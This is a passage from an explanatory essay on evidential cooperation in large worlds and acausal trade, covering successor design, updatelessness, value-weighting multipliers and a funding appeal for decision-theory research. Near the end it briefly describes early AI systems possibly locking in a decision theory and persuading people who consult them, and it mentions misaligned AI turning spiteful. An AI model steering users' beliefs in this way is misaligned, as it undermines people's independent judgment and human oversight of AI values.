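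Once you have seen whether another player paid, the probability that they paid is either 1 or 0, regardless of whether you pay. You therefore have no acausal influence over them, and EDT no longer gives you any reason to pay.

Most information does no such damage. Learning how a distant agent reasons might raise or lower your estimate of the influence between you, but Finnveden shows that on average the estimate stays the same, as long as nobody predicts or observes anybody else's choice. Successors could probably study distant values quite safely. The danger comes from learning what others chose, coming to reason so differently that old correlations disappear, or learning too much about one's own bargaining position.

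Finnveden illustrates the last of these with Alice and Bob, who each have a 50% chance of acquiring power. Suppose exactly one of them will, the winner can spend $1 to give the other $10, and each has an influence of 0.5 over the other. If Alice commits to helping before she knows who will win, she pays 50 cents on average and can expect an extra $2.50 from Bob. If she waits until she knows she has won, helping Bob costs her $1 and he has nothing to give in return.

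The insurance scheme among 100 civilizations has the same weakness. A civilization that knows it is one of the 60 successes ends up with 0.96 if they all share and 1.00 if none do, so it would rather not share. Trade among the successes is safer. If help is worth twice as much to its recipients as the same resources spent directly on their values, each success ends up with 1.10 by trading only with other successes, compared with 1.02 if the failures also receive a share. Waiting mainly puts at risk the help that successful civilizations would give to the values of those that failed. We would want that help if our own civilization failed.

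Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar point about consequential, long-lasting agreements in general. Some deals benefit everyone only while everyone is uncertain about the future, so the parties have to make them before they reflect seriously. Many people think we should delay consequential agreements until we know more and have reflected at length, but this could destroy some opportunities for cooperation, even if the reflection went well in every other respect.

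### Why Alice builds a successor that defects

Finnveden also considers what an EDT agent would want its successor to do. In his example, Alice and Bob each build a successor, and the successors then play the game in which each may pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice and Bob can each build either a machine that always defects or an agent that considers its correlation with the other successor. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will build the second kind.

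Two agents of the second kind would almost certainly make the same choice. If Alice built one, it would expect −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4 from paying and roughly nothing from refusing, so it would pay. But Alice is choosing what to build, and in this example her choice gives her no evidence about what Bob builds or what his successor does. If p is the probability that Bob's successor pays, she expects 10p − 1 from building the cooperator and 10p from building the defector, so she builds the defector.

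The answer could change if Bob could see what Alice had built. Finnveden suspects that, in general, without such observation, an agent following EDT wants its successor to cooperate based on the agent's own correlations at the time of the handover, not on any correlations the successor has.

This is a problem for the objector, who expects superintelligences to do ECL better partly because they may resemble one another more than they resemble us. Alice sees no value in her successor's closer resemblance to Bob's successor, because she can't treat her own choice as evidence of what she would get in return. However, Alice has complete control over her successor and makes one clear decision, whereas people will probably hand decisions over to AI gradually, and many of those involved won't be thinking about correlations.

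### Which agents a successor should help

If successors should serve the agents their makers were correlated with, they have to find out who those agents were. Influence that runs in only one direction makes this harder. Suppose Alice has an influence of 0.5 over Bob, Bob over Carol, and Carol over Alice, with no influence in the other direction. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice sends money to Bob, that is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she sends it to Carol, that is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice, so she gains 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 on average. She should therefore help the agent who can influence her, even though she can't influence that agent.

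Now suppose that each of these influences is equally likely to be total or nonexistent, independently of the others, and that it costs 10 cents to find out which. Alice has three policies to compare:

| Alice's policy | Average cost | Average return | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Carol without checking anything | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay Carol only if Alice turns out to influence Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
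| Pay Carol only if Carol turns out to influence Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

The second policy does badly because under it Bob pays only if he turns out to influence Carol, which is true half the time. Under the third policy, Bob pays Alice only if she turns out to influence him. Alice loses nothing from this condition, because whenever her choice affects his, he will find that it does.

So a successor should look for evidence about who could have influenced its maker. It should not count the maker's actual choice as evidence, because nobody can influence that choice once it is fixed. Finnveden still finds the result puzzling but is somewhat reassured by symmetrical cases, in which both parties simply gather easily obtained evidence about whether their correlation is strong enough to make a deal worthwhile.

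If this is right, the objector is correct to leave most of the research to successors. Present people would need to settle only that successors should help the agents we were correlated with. The successors could later work out who those agents were.

### The proposed commitment

Nguyen and Aldred propose a commitment to do your best from now on for the combined values of the agents you cooperate with. This leaves the details open, and is abstract enough that it doesn't matter that a distant civilization has completely different options from ours. The proposal requires that the commitment occurs naturally to many different agents, that they can make it, and that they are all in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to do so.

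The commenter who doubts that humans can make such a commitment thinks the third condition probably fails, because when your future self gets a chance to help other values, he will know he is making a fresh decision. His choice therefore won't be evidence that people in your present situation make the abstract commitment.

The commenter is also wary of irreversibly changing values on the basis of such a complicated argument. An idealized agent could adopt new values on the condition that it would return to its old ones if the argument turned out to be confused, but humans can't do that.

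The makers of an AI system might be able to commit it in advance to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), if they could control its values precisely enough. The objection is therefore stronger against personal resolutions to practise ECL than against decisions about how to build future AI. But anyone with that much control would already have solved much of the alignment problem, and a few people's private resolutions don't bind the companies or governments that will make those decisions.

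### Whether updatelessness removes the hurry

Updatelessness means acting on the policy you would have chosen before learning what you now know. An updateless Alice would help Bob even after learning that she won, because helping was the better policy beforehand. Similarly, an updateless civilization that succeeded would share with those that failed, if sharing had looked worthwhile before anyone knew who would succeed.

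In the comments on the FAQ, Nguyen raises the possibility that we might need to get people to commit before we know whether we will solve alignment. Nguyen also suggests that, if we do solve it, we might see that sharing was the right policy and follow it then. Nguyen doesn't choose between these views, and adds that the loss of influence over time could be real but negligible.

The second view works only if successors are updateless about the right things. An ordinary EDT agent that already knows Bob has no power has no reason to become updateless about that fact, since doing so would cost it $1. It does have a reason to commit to being updateless about facts it hasn't yet learned, but by then it has already lost some opportunities. So the objector still needs successors to reach a particular view without our help, but now the view is about updatelessness, and they may have to reach it early.

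It is unclear how early we would need to commit. We know almost nothing about what distant civilizations choose, so another few years of ordinary human learning would probably reduce our influence very little. The risk of losing influence should be greater once AI systems start learning about these choices quickly, or once we find out whether alignment has succeeded. This is a reason to have a policy ready by then, which is less demanding than committing today.

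### How much weight distant values should get now

People have to make some decisions before any successors exist. But *Which questions can't we punt?* places acausal trade among the areas that mainly concern later stages of AI development, where people can postpone more of the questions. It grants that these areas deserve some attention, but argues for working on timely questions rather than on whatever is important and neglected.

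ECL could still affect how people should rank the options they have today. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* compares benefiting your own values by x units with benefiting a randomly chosen civilization's values by one unit. Let f be the average overlap between your values and those of other civilizations, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Without ECL, a unit for a random civilization is worth f to you, so you should help your own values if x is greater than f.

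With ECL, each option is also evidence about what other civilizations will do. Let a be your average influence over them when you give more weight to those whose values overlap more with yours, and b the average when you give more weight to those whose values overlap less. The value you should place on a unit for a random civilization then changes as follows:

- Without ECL: f
- With ECL: f + (b/a)(1 − f)
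- The second divided by the first: 1 + (b/a)(1 − f)/f

To estimate f, Finnveden gives a one-third chance that you end up with fairly simple values, such as caring about pleasure, which a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values might share. Otherwise, you end up with complex values that overlap by 10% with those of other civilizations. This makes f about 18%. Finnveden feels "pretty clueless" about b/a and guesses one-third. The multiplier is then about 2.5, so you would care about a random civilization's values about 45% as much as your own, up from 18%. Finnveden expects that more thought would put the multiplier somewhere between 1.5 and 10.

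The multiplier changes a lot with both inputs:

| b/a | f = 5% | f = 18% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1/3 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 5.6 | 2 |

ECL makes the most difference to people who otherwise care little about alien values. If DiGiovanni and Buhler are right that the agents who correlate with you mostly share your values, b/a is close to zero and ECL changes almost nothing. Finnveden cites two earlier discussions of b/a, but a reader replies that one of them doesn't address it. That discussion argues for acting as though you correlate with agents who aren't exact copies of you, and such agents could still share your values.

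The model also assumes that other civilizations face a comparable choice and have about as much opportunity to help others as we do. Finnveden calls this "a bit shaky". The multiplier doesn't measure how valuable the work was to begin with.

Finnveden has in mind work to make misaligned AI behave better towards distant civilizations, for example by preventing it from becoming spiteful or unwilling to compromise. This scenario has no aligned successors to leave that work to, so the objector's usual answer doesn't apply. People would have to influence such an AI before they lose control of it. The estimate is therefore most relevant in the case where the objection is weakest, though it doesn't show that anyone knows how to exert that influence.

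ECL might also make it slightly less important to prevent human extinction from causes other than AI. If humans died out, aliens or a later intelligent species from Earth might settle much of the space we would have used. Finnveden estimates that only about 10% of the space we would otherwise reach first would stay empty. But Finnveden would be surprised if ECL justified giving random aliens' values more than half the weight of our own. Even at half weight, preventing extinction would keep more than half its value.

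### Cooperation between people with different priorities

Among longtermists, who give priority to improving the long-term future, some focus on bringing about good futures and others on preventing suffering. Finnveden also thinks each group should take especially good opportunities to help the other and avoid pursuing its own aims in ways that considerably set back the other's. In Finnveden's view, people in both groups should choose their work a little less by their values and a little more by what they are comparatively good at.

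Finnveden tentatively estimates that your decision is at least 10% as much evidence about the decisions of people who don't share your values as about the decisions of people who do. On this estimate, you should care at least 10% as much about their values as about your own. If the two groups are equally large and the weight is exactly 10%, you should give up one unit of what your group wants whenever that gives the other group more than ten units of what it wants. Members of both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways, which makes this correlation less speculative than one with aliens.

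Concern about suffering might also be more widespread in the universe than any particular human idea of a good future. If ten times as many agents shared your concern about suffering as shared your idea of a good future, but your influence over them was half as strong on average, ECL would increase the value of work against suffering fivefold, relative to work toward that future.

People choosing a career can't leave that choice to a superintelligence, so the objection is weak against this advice. But the two groups already have ordinary reasons to cooperate, since their members can talk to each other and remember who helped them. ECL adds the most to these reasons when one side could help the other a great deal and expects no visible return.

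Nguyen and Aldred report a conversation in which Oesterheld estimated the benefit of practising ECL more generally. By Oesterheld's values, acting on ECL is about as good as ignoring it and having 1.5 to 5 times the resources, with extra resources also going to the agents who share those values and are strongly correlated with Oesterheld. Finnveden's 1.5–10 instead concerns the value of one type of work. Oesterheld's estimate doesn't measure how much delay would lose, because an objector could accept it and still expect successors to collect nearly all the benefit later.

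### An appeal for urgent work

In an appeal for research money on Manifund, a site for funding projects, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Emery Cooper call the work urgent and say it "cannot be deferred to future AI-assisted humans".

The appeal's main reason is that an AI system can get stuck with a decision theory. An AI inclined towards causal decision theory will want its successors to be similarly inclined, and greater intelligence won't necessarily change that. Early AI systems could also persuade people of their views, since most people know little about decision theory and can consult a chatbot more easily than an expert. The successors and the humans they advise could then reinforce each other's mistakes. The appeal accepts that other decision theories can perpetuate themselves this way, and its stated aim is careful reflection before anyone locks in a naive view.

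The team also thought that acausal interactions might happen fairly early, and expected AI systems to remain worse at decision theory than at skills such as persuasion. That expectation looks weaker now that Kimi K2.6 can answer nearly 90% of a benchmark's capability questions correctly. The concern about attitudes looks stronger, because researchers later ran much the same experiment on Kimi that the appeal had proposed, and training shifted its stated views towards CDT. The team's detailed argument for urgency is available only on request, so it is hard for outsiders to assess.

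Thomas Larsen, one of the funders, thought the project very promising but worried that it might make no progress, or that any progress might do harm. The project received $80,050. In a later update, Nguyen reported that the team had concentrated on measuring and improving how well language models reason about questions that have no answer key, as in philosophy. Although the team's members had argued most directly against leaving the subject to AI-assisted humans, many of their most promising plans involved doing the research with AI assistants, which was one reason for this focus.
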